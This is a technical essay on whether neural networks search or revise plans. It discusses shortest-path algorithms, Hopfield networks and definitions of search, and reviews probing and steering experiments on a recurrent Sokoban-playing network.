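*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a more persistent failure. The study tried to teach a 30-billion-parameter model to solve nine kinds of puzzle by training it on the written-out steps of programs that solve them. The model did well on puzzles that need only a straightforward calculation, but poorly on a type of coded arithmetic in which symbols replace digits, the operations are hidden, and numbers may be written backwards. A program that backtracks solves about 71% of these coded puzzles.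 The trained model solved between 1% and 7%, even though the study tried eleven ways of writing out the search.

The model did the sums correctly on 97% to 100% of lines. But when a line ended by ruling a candidate in or out, that verdict followed from the line's own numbers only 16% to 57% of the time. The model had learned the format of these lines but had not learned to base the verdict on the numbers. To test whether search was the obstacle, the study put the key to the code in the prompt, and accuracy rose from 3% to 57%. Half the key raised it only to 4.8%. These figures come from 42 puzzles.

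This doesn't show that language models can't learn to write out a backtracking search, since the CountDown models of Qin and colleagues did. It covers one benchmark with a single training run for each setup. Larger models were tested only by prompting, with a limit of 7,680 tokens, and they did not include the strongest models of 2026. The tasks also differ. In CountDown, the text repeats the remaining numbers at each step, and a dead end is a number that doesn't equal the target. In the coded puzzles, a model has to keep track of a growing set of guesses about symbols and check them against several equations.

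The winners of the competition that supplied the puzzles avoided most of the search. They worked out in advance which solutions fit each of 4,205 patterns of repeated symbols and trained their model to memorize the list. The model then recalled a few candidates and checked them with a short depth-first search. They scored 0.92 across all the puzzles, compared with 0.85 for the study's own model. Memorizing the list beforehand, like the propagation in Freuder's theorem, leaves fewer wrong guesses to undo.

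### How much of the necessity claim survives

Search does not require backtracking by definition, because breadth-first search is search and has no plan to revise. The claim that a network must backtrack is more plausible if it is restricted to networks that face unforced choices and can't hold all the options at once. Even then, there must be too many options to hold after merging equivalent ones, and the network must not have memorized the answers in training. The network also needs enough steps to go back, or it won't solve the puzzles reliably.

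The absence of revision is hard to interpret without knowing the puzzle. In a small maze, a network that only extends its plan could be spreading a search wave through the maze, following both corridors at a fork, or guessing well. The absence is more informative when the puzzles are large, the hints are poor and the network still succeeds. In that case, the network either holds alternatives that the probes have missed or has found a shortcut.

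One way to tell a network that holds its options in parallel from one that revises is to make the puzzles wider, with more distinct options at each step, while keeping the solutions equally long and the hints equally poor. A network that holds its options in parallel should do well up to some width and then start to fail. A network that revises should need more ticks as the puzzles get wider, and should fail if it has to act early. If neither happens, the network is probably not choosing among the added options.

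## The case that revising a plan is not enough for search

Refuting the claim that revision is sufficient for search requires a process that revises its plan without searching. Ordinary shortest-path algorithms often replace one route with another partway through, but it is less clear whether they search.

### A better route without a guess

Suppose a traveller at S wants to reach G. One road leads straight from S to G and costs 5. Other roads lead from S to A, from A to B and from B to G, and each costs 1. All the roads are one-way. The Bellman-Ford method, a standard way to compute shortest paths, gives each place an estimate of its distance to G. G starts at 0 and every other place starts at infinity, meaning that the method has found no route from there yet. In each round, every place v applies the rule

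d(v) ← the smaller of d(v) and the lowest value of cost(v, u) + d(u),

where u ranges over the places that a road from v leads to. All places update at once from the previous round's estimates. Each place also stores its next hop, the neighbour that gave it its current estimate.

| Round | Estimate at B | Estimate at A | Estimate at S | Next hop from S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | none |
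| 1 | 1 | ∞ | 5 | G |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | G |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | A |

A traveller who had to leave after round 1 or 2 would take the direct road. In round 3, the method compares 5 with 1 + 2 = 3 at S, and the route through A and B replaces the direct road. The method has rerouted without ever making a guess. Estimates never rise, because the method replaces a place's value only when it finds a smaller one. The 5 was the correct total for a real route, which the traveller can still take, but it is no longer the lowest.

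A defender of the sufficiency claim might answer that S does search in round 3, since it compares two routes and picks the cheaper one. But if the direct road had cost 2, S would get the value 2 in round 1, keep it after comparing it with 3 in round 3, and never change its next hop. S would then revise in one run and not in the other, as depth-first search does in the six-square maze. Since S compares routes in both runs, the comparison makes it a search either in both or in neither.

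This example does not refute the more careful criterion, which requires guidance, failure and a live alternative, because the direct road never failed. A variant of the six-square maze is a harder case for it. In the original maze, S leads left through A to the dead end C and right through B and D to G. In the variant, the corridors are also one-way, leading away from S. Every square starts with the value 0, and G keeps that value. In each round, every other square takes a value one higher than the lowest value among the squares it leads to, or infinity if it leads nowhere. The traveller at S plans to step to whichever of A and B has the lower value, and picks A if they tie.

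A and B tie at the start and again after round 1, and ties go to A, so the plan goes through A. C's value becomes infinite in round 1, which makes A's value infinite in round 2. B's value is then 2, so the plan switches to B. All three conditions hold, because the step to A would have guided the traveller, the plan dropped it because A cannot lead to G, and nothing had rejected B. Yet this is little more than dead-end filling with a default direction added. The values only rise, and they would be the same in every round if ties went to B instead.

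The defender could add a fourth condition, that the process examined the step because it was in the plan. Depth-first search meets this condition, since it looks at C only because it has stepped into A. Beam search doesn't, because it extends all its candidates regardless of which one leads. This is acceptable if the conditions are only meant to be sufficient for search. A change of leader in a beam would no longer count as a sign of search, but beam search could still be search.

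### Which variable is the plan?

The Bellman-Ford run is monotone in its distances but not in its next hop. Computer scientists have described shortest paths in both ways. *Well-founded and Stable Semantics of Logic Programs with Aggregates* discusses a logic program that builds each shortest path of n + 1 steps from a shortest path of n steps. This recursive definition takes a minimum, which is non-monotone here because adding a shorter route makes an earlier statement about which route is shortest false.

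*Convergence of Datalog over (Pre-) Semirings* (2021) expresses the problem as a single rule about costs:

T(X,Y) := E(X,Y) ⊕ ⨁_Z T(X,Z) ⊗ E(Z,Y).

E is the length of a road, T is the shortest distance found so far, ⊕ takes the smaller of two numbers and ⊗ adds them. Starting from infinity, repeated use of the rule can lower T but never raise it, so if a shorter distance counts as progress, the process never loses progress.

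With a different kind of value, the same rule computes the several shortest paths between two places instead of just the shortest. If each place in the example kept its two shortest path lengths, S would hold 5 after round 1, and 3 and 5 after round 3. The direct road would stay in memory but drop to second place. A researcher who probed only the top entry would see a reroute, but probing both entries would show that a path had been added.

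Some programs exploit the monotone description. *SAT Modulo Monotonic Theories* (2014) deals with solvers that decide, edge by edge, which connections a graph contains. Adding an edge can shorten the shortest path between two points but never lengthen it. So once the accepted edges contain a route of length at most C, the solver can treat "the shortest path has length at most C" as true whatever it decides about the remaining edges. It can't do the same with "the best first step is towards G", because a later edge can open a shorter route that starts with a different step.

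Requiring a partial plan to guide actions doesn't determine which of these descriptions is right, because the traveller acts on the next hop, which comes from the distances.

A researcher can also test which variable the later steps depend on. If the researcher erases S's next hop after round 1, S's estimate still falls to 3 in round 3 and S gets A as its next hop, so the erased value played no part in finding the better route. If the researcher instead changes S's estimate from 5 to 2, the route through A never replaces the direct road, and the traveller takes the direct road. The later rounds therefore depend on the distances, and the next hop only records the result. In depth-first search, the later steps depend on the current path itself, because replacing the path S–A with S–B makes the search continue from B.

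This suggests that a dropped step is better evidence of search when the rest of the computation depended on it. None of the sources named here proposes testing for that dependence. Such a test is also hard to run on a trained network, because the network could store a plan in two places at once.

Trained networks can carry out this calculation, so the problem isn't limited to textbook methods. In a graph neural network, each point of a graph repeatedly updates its numbers from those of its neighbours. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) shows that such a network with suitable weights approximates one step of Bellman-Ford. *MINAR* (2026) presents a method for finding the small part of a network that does a task, and recovers a Bellman-Ford circuit from a trained two-layer network. The test graphs had up to 200 points.

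Two layers correspond to two rounds, so an exact version of that network would still give S the value 5 in the example. A third layer would produce the switch to A. These networks output distances and take no actions, so they have no plan. But an agent that used the distances to choose its moves would have a plan, and a probe could detect the plan changing.

### Networks that settle

Some networks have no step that compares two routes. Hopfield and Tank (1985), in *"Neural" Computation of Decisions in Optimization Problems*, built one for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest closed tour that visits every city once. They set the connections by hand instead of training them. For ten cities the network has 100 units, one for each pairing of a city with a position in the tour, and each unit's activity lies between 0 and 1. Units for the same city inhibit each other, since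 a city can have only one position, and so do units for the same position. Units that put two cities next to each other in the tour inhibit each other in proportion to the distance between the cities.

These connections define a quantity called energy, which is lowest for short, valid tours. Because the connections between units are symmetric, the network always settles into a stable state. The same tour can be written in 20 ways (ten starting cities and two directions), and if all units start equal, nothing favors one way over the others, so Hopfield and Tank added a little random noise to the starting values.

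They ran the network from 20 random starts, and it settled on a valid tour in 16. About half of the runs ended in one of the two shortest tours out of 181,440 possible ones. With 30 cities, their best tour from a preliminary study was about 5 long, compared with 4.26 for the shortest tour they knew of and 12.5 for an average random one.

Midway through a run, Hopfield and Tank's network does not yet represent a single tour. In one run, city A was active at positions 6 and 7, while B, C and D shared positions 9, 10 and 1. Hopfield and Tank interpret such states as "the simultaneous consideration of many similar tours", which the network narrows until one is left. Activities between 0 and 1 matter, since a version limited to exactly 0 or 1 found tours little better than random.

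This network has no identifiable list of candidate tours, but one option can still replace another. Suppose two units, x and y, stand for two cities competing for one position. In each round, each unit loses 0.2 times the other's activity and gains a fixed amount, 0.1 for x and 0.2 for y. Activity stays between 0 and 1. If x starts at 0.6 and y at 0.5, they are at 0.60 and 0.58 after one round, 0.58 and 0.66 after two, and 0 and 1 after ten. If the stronger unit counts as the plan, the plan changes from x to y in round 2. The energy, 0.2xy − 0.1x − 0.2y, falls in every round, from −0.10 to −0.20. As with Bellman-Ford, one quantity moves in a single direction while the leading option changes.

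One reply is that settling is itself a local search for low energy. Parberry and Tseng's *Are Hopfield Networks Faster Than Conventional Computers?* supports this for a simpler type of network, in which each unit is either on or off and only one changes at a time. In this search, each complete pattern is a candidate, and every change moves the network to a neighbouring pattern with lower energy until it reaches a local minimum, a pattern that no single change can improve. Because the energy always falls, the network never returns to a pattern it has left, although a single unit may switch on and off again. It therefore avoids repeating failures without keeping a record of them.

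The reply has to rest on how the network works rather than on the problem it solves. Computer scientists class finding a stable state of such a network among the hardest local optimization problems, but this classification describes only the problem. Parberry and Tseng show that when the network's connections can be drawn on a flat surface without crossing, an ordinary algorithm can find a stable state in polynomial time, while the network itself may take exponential time. Both find a stable state, but only the network does so by moving from one pattern to a neighbouring one.

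For the travelling salesman network, the reply is convincing. The programmers supplied the distances and the rules for a valid tour, and the network found the tour. Someone who thinks search requires an explicit list of options can still deny that this is search, but they would also have to deny that much of what programmers call local search is search. Hopfield and Tank's network searches poorly in one respect, because it can't leave a local minimum once it has settled there, whereas simulated annealing can because it sometimes accepts worse states. Some networks trained on Sudoku also settle on wrong answers.

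A trained recurrent network, however, may have no energy function. Its connections are usually not symmetric, so nothing guarantees that it settles or that anything improves when one state replaces another. It could alternate between two routes forever, revising its plan at every tick, and this would not count as search under any plausible definition. The local-search reply therefore works only when someone has identified what the changes improve.

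### Other tests for search

One alternative test is whether the same machinery still works when the goal changes, regardless of how the plan is revised. John Wentworth defended this idea in 2022 in the comments on *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. In his view, a search process takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it or scores well. Listing possible actions and checking their consequences is one way to do this, but a very inefficient one. Someone planning a trip to the shops may first look for a free hour and then pick the shop nearest to where they will be, without comparing whole trips.

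Ivan Vendrov, who wrote the post, objected that this definition covers Gauss-Jordan elimination, a fixed procedure that solves linear equations without evaluating any candidate. Another commenter thought it even covered lookup tables. Wentworth replied that the definition excludes methods that work only for a small number of problems.

Bellman-Ford does well on this test. To send the traveller to B instead of G, one sets B to 0 at the start and runs the same rule. A gets the value 1 in round 1, and S gets 2 in round 2, with A as its next hop. The run with goal G rerouted and the run with goal B only extended, but both used the same method, so the test classifies them the same way. Whether it classifies them as search depends on how broad the class of problems must be, since Bellman-Ford handles any goal and any road costs but only shortest-path problems.

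A network that revises its plans would still fail the test if, for example, it had only learned to swap one memorized route for another whenever a certain wall appears. It could also pass without ever revising, as long as its plans followed a new goal. NicholasKees and janus expect even some systems trained with a single goal to be retargetable, because a search that breaks a problem into subproblems has to pursue a different target for each. They suggest looking for the part of the network that supplies the target, but say that nobody knows what form a target takes in a learned search. A researcher may have to find the goal inside the network before running the test.

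Abram Demski's 2019 essay *Selection vs Control* instead distinguishes selection from control. A selection process can construct any option in a space, get feedback on how good it is, and try again. Only its final output matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows one path, and every decision along it matters. Demski thinks that *Risks from Learned Optimization* restricted the word "optimizer" to selection, and he questions that choice. A controller that does no selection internally might still be powerful and badly misaligned, although it would not become so by explicitly planning to deceive anyone.

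Many controllers revise without selecting. A thermostat turns the heating on and off in response to the temperature, not because a candidate failed. A network that revises its plan is selecting if it drafts a plan, gets some evaluation of it and moves on to another before anything depends on the choice, but it is doing control if it only corrects a single course as new information arrives. A network that never revises can also be selecting, since Demski's most basic example of selection is a filter that accepts some options and rejects others in a single pass. Demski also counts local search as selection, which favours the reply about settling networks.

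The distinction is hard to apply because selection and control often contain each other. A chess program is a controller, since it has to play each game well, but it chooses its moves by selection. Within that selection, another controller decides which option to evaluate next. It can't take back the computing time it spends, so Demski says it has "no back-tracking". A single program can therefore drop candidates at one level while never going back at another. Demski suggests that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of system, but remains "somewhat confused" about this. That fits the Bellman-Ford example, where the answer also depended on what one chose to look at.

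Vendrov treats search as a matter of degree, where a process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before returning the best one. Gradient descent and A* are central examples because they typically evaluate millions of candidates on realistic problems, and a thermostat is the central counterexample. People solving problems may evaluate a few dozen options and rely on abstractions and analogies for the rest, which Vendrov calls "not very search-like". An algorithm that ran five steps of gradient descent over a billion numbers and then acted wouldn't be very search-like either, because its result would come mostly from whatever set up the starting point.

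A reroute scores low on this scale because it suggests only that the network represented at least two options, and a breadth-first search can go through far more than two. A network that keeps switching among many routes would score higher, and one that extends a single route without considering any other would score near the bottom.

But counting candidates requires knowing what a candidate is, and the travelling salesman network has none to count until the end. NicholasKees and janus offer a measure that avoids this problem. A process that finds one solution among 2^N possibilities has done N bits of optimization, and one can ask where those bits came from. Narrowing 181,440 tours to one takes about 17.5 bits, however many tours the network considered. But the measure alone doesn't separate search from other kinds of narrowing, such as an image classifier's choice of one label.

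*Searching for Searching for Search*, a 2024 post, concludes that any definition broad enough to cover every kind of search is too broad to help find search in a network. It proposes looking for the smaller steps that make up search, such as generating, evaluating, comparing, modifying and eliminating options. Revising a plan is a sign of modifying or eliminating, so a network that revises shows only one or two of these steps, and a researcher would still have to look for the others. A network that only extends its plan may be generating and comparing options without ever eliminating one from its plan.

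The steps can be hard to tell apart, since merging two options has the same effect as modifying one and eliminating the other. The post also counts binary search, which starts with every option and discards half at each step, as a kind of search. By that standard, a process that only discards options could be searching without ever making a guess. The post adds that many of these algorithms have no single overall goal, so finding search in a network might not reveal the network's goal.

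## Whether a Sokoban network weighs a plan before replacing it

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the problem's size. Nobody knows a method that solves all large levels quickly.

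Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the network that most of this research concerns in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). The design is called DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, and DRC(3,3) is the version with three layers and three ticks per move. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent network whose memory has the same layout as the board. In DRC(3,3), each layer's long-term memory, or cell state, holds 32 numbers for every square. At each tick, a layer updates a square from the 3 × 3 block around it and from a summary of the whole board. Apart from that summary, information spreads by about one square per layer, or three squares per tick. The memory carries over between moves, so the network can start a plan during one move and continue it during the next.

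Training rewarded the network for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels, and gave it a small penalty for every step. This training is called model-free because the network gets no simulator of the game and no search procedure. If the network predicts the result of a push, it learned to do so from the rewards. The standard levels have four boxes and a playable area of 8 × 8 squares.

### The effect of extra thinking time

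Guez and colleagues judged planning by whether a network behaved as a planner should, coping with new situations, learning from relatively little data and making good use of extra time. DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels of the basic difficulty. To test the use of extra time, they made the trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that it ran more ticks on an unchanged board. This raised the solve rate by about 5% on medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker network had failed to solve in ten attempts. A simpler recurrent network without a board-shaped memory did not improve with the extra steps.

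In *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), at the AI safety organisation FAR AI, repeated the experiment. Their network solved 76.6% of 50,000 medium levels without extra time and 81.3% with six extra steps, a gain of 4.7 percentage points. Further steps didn't help. Taufeeque and colleagues later gave the gain as 4.7% when summarising the argument of Guez and colleagues, but the figure seems to come from this replication.

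Six extra steps let the network solve another 6.87% of the levels, but made it fail 2.23% that it had solved without them. In one level from a different collection, it succeeded with up to 16 extra steps and failed with 32 or more. So when the network thinks longer, it sometimes replaces a good plan with a bad one or loses the good plan.

On one medium level, the agent first pushes box C one square to the right if it gets no extra time. By the time it goes back to push box A onto its target, box B can no longer reach its own. After six steps of waiting, the agent starts with A and solves the level. Across all the levels it solved only with extra time, it took longer to place the first three boxes, which suggests that without that time it tends to start with whatever is easy. But these results don't show whether the agent had planned to start with C and then dropped that plan. It may have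 had no plan for A and B at first and filled one in while it waited.

The agent sometimes takes time without being forced to, walking in a circle back to where it was without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of these cycles start within the first five steps of a level, and about 75% of the early ones disappear if the agent has to stand still for six steps first. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also replaced cycles anywhere in a level with the same number of waiting steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then behaved exactly as before for at least 30 steps. In an expanded version of the paper, the team retrained the network with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving. The agent waited more, but the total time it spent waiting or circling stayed about the same.

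The expanded version also tracks the plan during these cycles, using a probe trained to read planned box pushes from the network's memory. The probe's F1 score is high only if it finds most of the pushes that will happen and predicts few that won't. On hard levels, F1 was 51.1% at the start of a cycle and 68.1% at comparable moments outside cycles. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 otherwise. The plan also grew faster during cycles, by 2.03 squares per step compared with 1.37. So the agent tends to circle when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster while it does. The network doesn't seem to represent that it is circling, since a probe trained to detect this did poorly (F1 of 31.0%, against 12.8% for always answering yes).

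The same team's forum post, *Pacing Outside the Box*, calls the network a mesa-optimizer. A commenter asked what evidence showed that the network used the extra time for planning or search, since it might instead be extracting more complex features from the current board, as a deeper network without recurrence would.

This is a good objection to the behavioural evidence, because almost any calculation done in rounds improves with more of them. In the road example, Bellman-Ford involved no guessing but still needed three rounds to find the better route. Depth can also replace repetition in Sokoban. When Guez and colleagues trained on medium levels, a network with nine different layers and one tick solved 94%, compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3).

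However, a network that extracts deeper features can also be planning. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained a network with no memory between moves and found that a probe could read planned box pushes from it with an F1 of 84.5%. The plan improved from layer to layer through the early and middle layers. The objection therefore depends on what the layers or ticks do to the plan.

### Reading the plan from the network's memory

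Bush and colleagues studied this question in a DRC(3,3) network that they trained themselves. They guessed that the network would plan square by square, since a push changes only nearby squares, so they looked for two concepts. Agent approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square. Box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The right value depends on the agent's later moves, so the researchers let the agent play each level to the end and then labelled every square at every move.

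The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer and each concept. The smallest probes take as input only the 32 numbers that the layer's cell state holds for one square, and have 160 adjustable weights (32 for each of the five values). A probe this small is unlikely to compute a route by itself. As a further check, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw board instead of the network's memory. Most squares have the label "never", so they scored the probes by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the five values so that the most common value doesn't dominate.

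The probes on the cell state did far better than those on the raw board at all three layers. Giving a probe the 3 × 3 block of squares around the square it was predicting helped a lot on the raw board but hardly at all on the cell state. This suggests that the network stores the plan for a square at that square. The decoded values, drawn as arrows, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, though often with mistakes such as a missing arrow. The box routes have far fewer mistakes than the agent's path.

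To see how plans develop, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The macro F1 for both concepts rose over these ticks. The researchers interpret this as the plans getting better. But the score measures how well a plan matches what the agent went on to do, whether or not that solved the level, so a bad plan that the agent carried out in full would score well.

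They also saved copies of the network every million steps during early training. The copies whose plans the probes could read well gained most from extra thinking time. This connects the decoded plan to the behaviour Guez and colleagues measured, although the two could also have improved together for some other reason.

### Routes that change between ticks

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is mainly pictures of the decoded box routes. Bush and colleagues show five levels in which the network replaces a route that can't work, and five in which it switches a box to a different target.

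In one level of the first kind, the plan after the first tick takes the upper-left box to the central target by a short route down a corridor. The box would block the corridor, so the agent couldn't get to the left of the box to push it along, or reach the lower-left box and its target. Over the following ticks, a longer route that avoids the corridor replaces this one. In another level, the plan after the first tick follows the shortest route to a target, but that route needs a push to the left that the agent can't make. By the second tick, the route has changed.

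The second kind involves two boxes that compete for one target. In one level, the plan during the first three ticks sends both the upper-left and the lower-left box to the leftmost target. The upper-left box can't reach any other target, so the level can't be solved if the lower-left box takes this one. During the fourth and fifth ticks, the lower-left box's route changes to end at a target at the top. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent has learned that a box on a target fills it, and that it uses this to evaluate its plans.

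The network doesn't always resolve such conflicts. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found a level in which their agent tries indefinitely to push two boxes onto the same target. The five successes are still valid, but a handful of examples is too few to tell how reliable the ability is.

### Steering the agent by editing its plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether the decoded plans affect the network's behaviour by editing them. A probe learns one direction in the space of a square's 32 numbers for each value of its concept. Adding the direction for "never" to those numbers pushes the network towards representing that the agent will never step on that square. The other values work the same way.

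The researchers built two sets of 200 levels, each made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. In the first set, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one. In the second, three boxes stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short route or a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. At every step, the researchers added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction the agent or box should take, and stopped once the agent or box had moved on. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar size.

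| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The clearest result is for box routes at layer 3, where the probe vectors succeeded in 80.6% of levels and the random vectors almost never did. At layer 1 the difference is only about 25 percentage points, so there is weaker evidence that the box routes decoded there are the plan the agent follows.

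The random baselines for the agent's path are surprisingly high and vary a lot. At layers 2 and 3, their standard deviations are about 37 points, larger than their averages. With only five random vectors per layer, a spread that large means at least one vector at each of these layers worked in more than 60% of levels. Perhaps any large disturbance on the short path can break the plan there, leaving the agent with the long path. The probe vectors still do much better, and their results hardly vary.

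Garriga-Alonso and colleagues criticise this test for using 200 handmade toy levels. The results are somewhat different in ordinary play, where Taufeeque and colleagues tried edits along probe directions at 10,000 moments from standard levels. Their edits worked in 82.5% of cases for box pushes and 20.7% for the agent's own movements. The two sets of results are compatible, since the agent in Bush and colleagues' first set has to walk to the boxes before it can push any, and its own path matters while it is walking.

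These experiments meet the guidance condition of the reconstructed criterion, at least for the plan the network holds when it acts. They don't show that the network evaluates anything, because an edit that marks a route as "never" already rejects that route, and the network only has to continue from there.

### Whether the dropped routes failed

In all ten examples from Bush and colleagues, the network drops a bad route while the board stays unchanged, which appears to meet the failure condition. In each of the first five, the old route couldn't have worked, and the new one avoids the obstacle. However, all ten come from levels that the researchers designed to make plans easy to see, and they describe this part of their evidence as qualitative.

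The ten examples also come from all three layers, including layer 1, where editing box routes worked least well. In six of them, the pictures show the plan once per move, so the agent could have moved between pictures. The other four show every tick of the first two moves. In the level where both boxes head for the leftmost target, the plan changes during the fourth and fifth ticks, after the agent's first move had changed the board, although that one step probably made little difference to the box routes.

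The route that changes between the first and second tick avoids both problems, because it comes from layer 3 and the agent could not have moved in the meantime. However, the network chooses a move only after its third tick, so it could not have followed a route that was gone by the second. To test guidance here, a researcher would have to read out the move the network would choose from its state after the first tick. A simpler option is to look for routes that last until the end of a move and then change while the agent is standing still.

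Even a clean example of a network replacing its plan would leave another explanation open. Information takes several ticks to cross the board, so the first route may reflect only what the squares near the box and the target allow. The network would then drop that route when information about a blocked corridor arrives. That would be delayed propagation, as in dead-end filling. The network's early plans can cause moves that ruin a level, so they are more than a list of squares that nothing has ruled out. But a plan can guide moves with little that could be called search, as the default direction did in the one-way maze.

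To separate the two explanations, a researcher could erase the short route right after it appears and see when the long one forms. If the long route forms at the same tick as before, the network didn't need to try the short route to detect that it was blocked. If the short route returns first, or the long one forms later, the network's choice of the long route probably depended on having tried the short one.

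Garriga-Alonso and colleagues searched for a more direct sign of evaluation, a stored value for each plan. The network outputs an estimate of the reward it expects, and probes that see the whole board predict this estimate almost perfectly. The researchers think those probes are indirectly counting the squares the agent will step on. Probes that see one square at a time do worse, explaining 41% to 79% of the variation depending on the layer, and their predictions across the board showed no sign of separate values for different plans. The researchers conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, value them and select among them. A network that evaluates a route locally, by cancelling it where it meets an obstacle, would not need such values. This fits the pruning mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues found in the weights.

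The agent also abandons routes that haven't failed. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues built a level with two equally good paths. The agent walked three steps to the right, came back to the start and went left. When the researchers used a probe's directions to impose either path at the first step, the agent followed it to the end. Nothing was wrong with the path on the right, so this change of plan doesn't meet the failure condition. It looks more like the network held two routes at nearly equal strength and the stronger one changed. Some of the replacements in the other examples could have the same cause and remove a bad route only by chance.

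### Counting the steps that disappear

Average F1 can rise whether a network revises its plan or only extends it. Suppose the agent will push a box across 12 squares. One network's early plan consists of six of these squares, and the network later adds the other six. Another network's early plan consists of eight of the right squares and four from a different route, and the network later drops those four and adds the four it was missing. Both early plans have an F1 of 67%, and both final plans have an F1 of 100%. The share of planned squares that are right can also rise without revision. Adding the four missing squares to the second plan would raise that share from 8 in 12 to 12 in 16, even with the four wrong squares still in the plan.

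Plan length has the same weakness because it reflects only net change. A plan that grows by two squares may have gained two, or gained five and lost three. The faster growth during cycles therefore shows that the network adds more than it removes, but not whether it removes anything.

Counting removed steps would show how often the network revises its plans rather than only extending them. For each square and each tick, a researcher would record whether an arrow appears, disappears or changes direction. The agent would stand still during the count so that completed moves couldn't account for any removals. The probe will sometimes misread a weak arrow, so an arrow should count as part of the plan only if it lasts several ticks. If removals are rare across thousands of ordinary levels, the network mostly extends its plans, and Bush and colleagues' ten examples are exceptions. If removals are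 common, the examples are typical at least in that respect.

Next, the researcher would compare how often steps disappear from the plan when they could not have been part of any solution and when they could. If 30% of the unworkable steps and 5% of the workable ones disappear at each tick, the network responds to something connected with failure. If both disappear at the same rate, its plans are merely unstable. Sorting the steps requires a solver that can check whether a level still has a solution when a box follows a given route. This is feasible but slow, because each level would need many checks and the A* solver that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues used took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level on one processor. The solver would also have to consider different orders of pushes, since a box route may work only after another box has moved out of the way.

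The same records would help with the live-alternative condition. In all ten examples a new route or target replaces the old one, but each sequence of pictures covers at most six moves, and no experiment tests whether the network keeps a record of what it has rejected. If a removed route often comes back while the board is unchanged, the network probably has no usable record of its failures. If removed routes do not return, either the network has such a record or the obstacle that cancelled the route is still suppressing it. Erasing the network's memory of the route while leaving the obstacle in view would help to separate these cases, because it would remove only the stored record.

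## How the Sokoban network's weights extend and prune plans

Pictures of a plan at successive ticks show which steps disappear, but not what removes them. The weights can show what removes them, because a recurrent network applies the same weights at every tick and on every level. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced the planning process through the weights of the DRC(3,3) network that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues had trained. Taufeeque and colleagues later revised the paper for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026 and retitled it *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

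### Where the network stores its plan

Besides its cell state, each of the network's three layers has a hidden state, a second set of 32 numbers per square that it passes to the next layer and to its own next tick. The hidden state matters more for planning. When the researchers replaced the cell state with its average at the start of every move, performance fell by about 21%, but when they did the same to the hidden state, the network solved no levels.

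Each of the 32 numbers, taken across all the squares, forms a map of the board called a channel. The three layers have 96 channels in total. The researchers inspected them all and labelled most by what activates them. Twenty channels show where boxes will move, 10 show where the agent will move, and 29 combine several directions. These 59 are the path channels. Of the other 37, eight mostly mark targets, eight indicate the next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

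Each box channel represents one direction, so a high value at a square in a box-right channel means a box will move right from there. A route is a chain of neighbouring squares with high values, and passes from one channel to another where it turns. Other weights copy the box routes into the agent's path and extract the move for the square where the agent stands. They then spread that move over the whole board, and the final part of the network takes it as input.

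Taufeeque and colleagues checked these labels by editing the channels at 10,000 moments of play to make the agent choose a different move. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the box channels and in about 99% for the channels that hold the next move. The box channels also hold information about future moves. A linear formula given the agent's and boxes' future moves predicted the channels' values with an average correlation of 66%, compared with 21% for a formula given only the current board.

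Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels cover the moves after that, up to about fifty. The network needs both kinds when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. If the first box will go right and the second will later go down, a short-term channel holds "right" and a long-term channel holds "down". While "right" is active, it suppresses "down" in the short-term channels. Once the first box has passed, the suppression ends and "down" moves from the long-term channel to a short-term one. In the short-term channels alone, this looks like a reroute because one direction replaces another, but the network is carrying out its plan unchanged.

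To test whether the path channels store the plan, the researchers replaced the values in a group of channels with those the network would have computed from the previous board alone, starting with an empty memory. The channels could still respond to the board but could not carry anything over from earlier moves. On medium levels, this lowered the solve rate by 57.6% when applied to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when applied to the other 37 channels. Because the first group is larger, the researchers also did this to 37 path channels picked at random, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%, about four times as much as for the 37 other channels.

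So the path channels hold most of the information the network carries from move to move. The remaining 10.5% matters for whether the network searches, because some information outside the path channels helps on some levels, and it could include a record of routes that have already failed.

### How a route grows

The weights applied to the board image activate a few squares next to each box and each target. In a box-right channel, these are squares to the right of a box, which the box would cross if pushed right, and squares to the left of a target, from which a box pushed right would arrive. The network therefore starts a route at both ends before it has computed anything about the squares between them.

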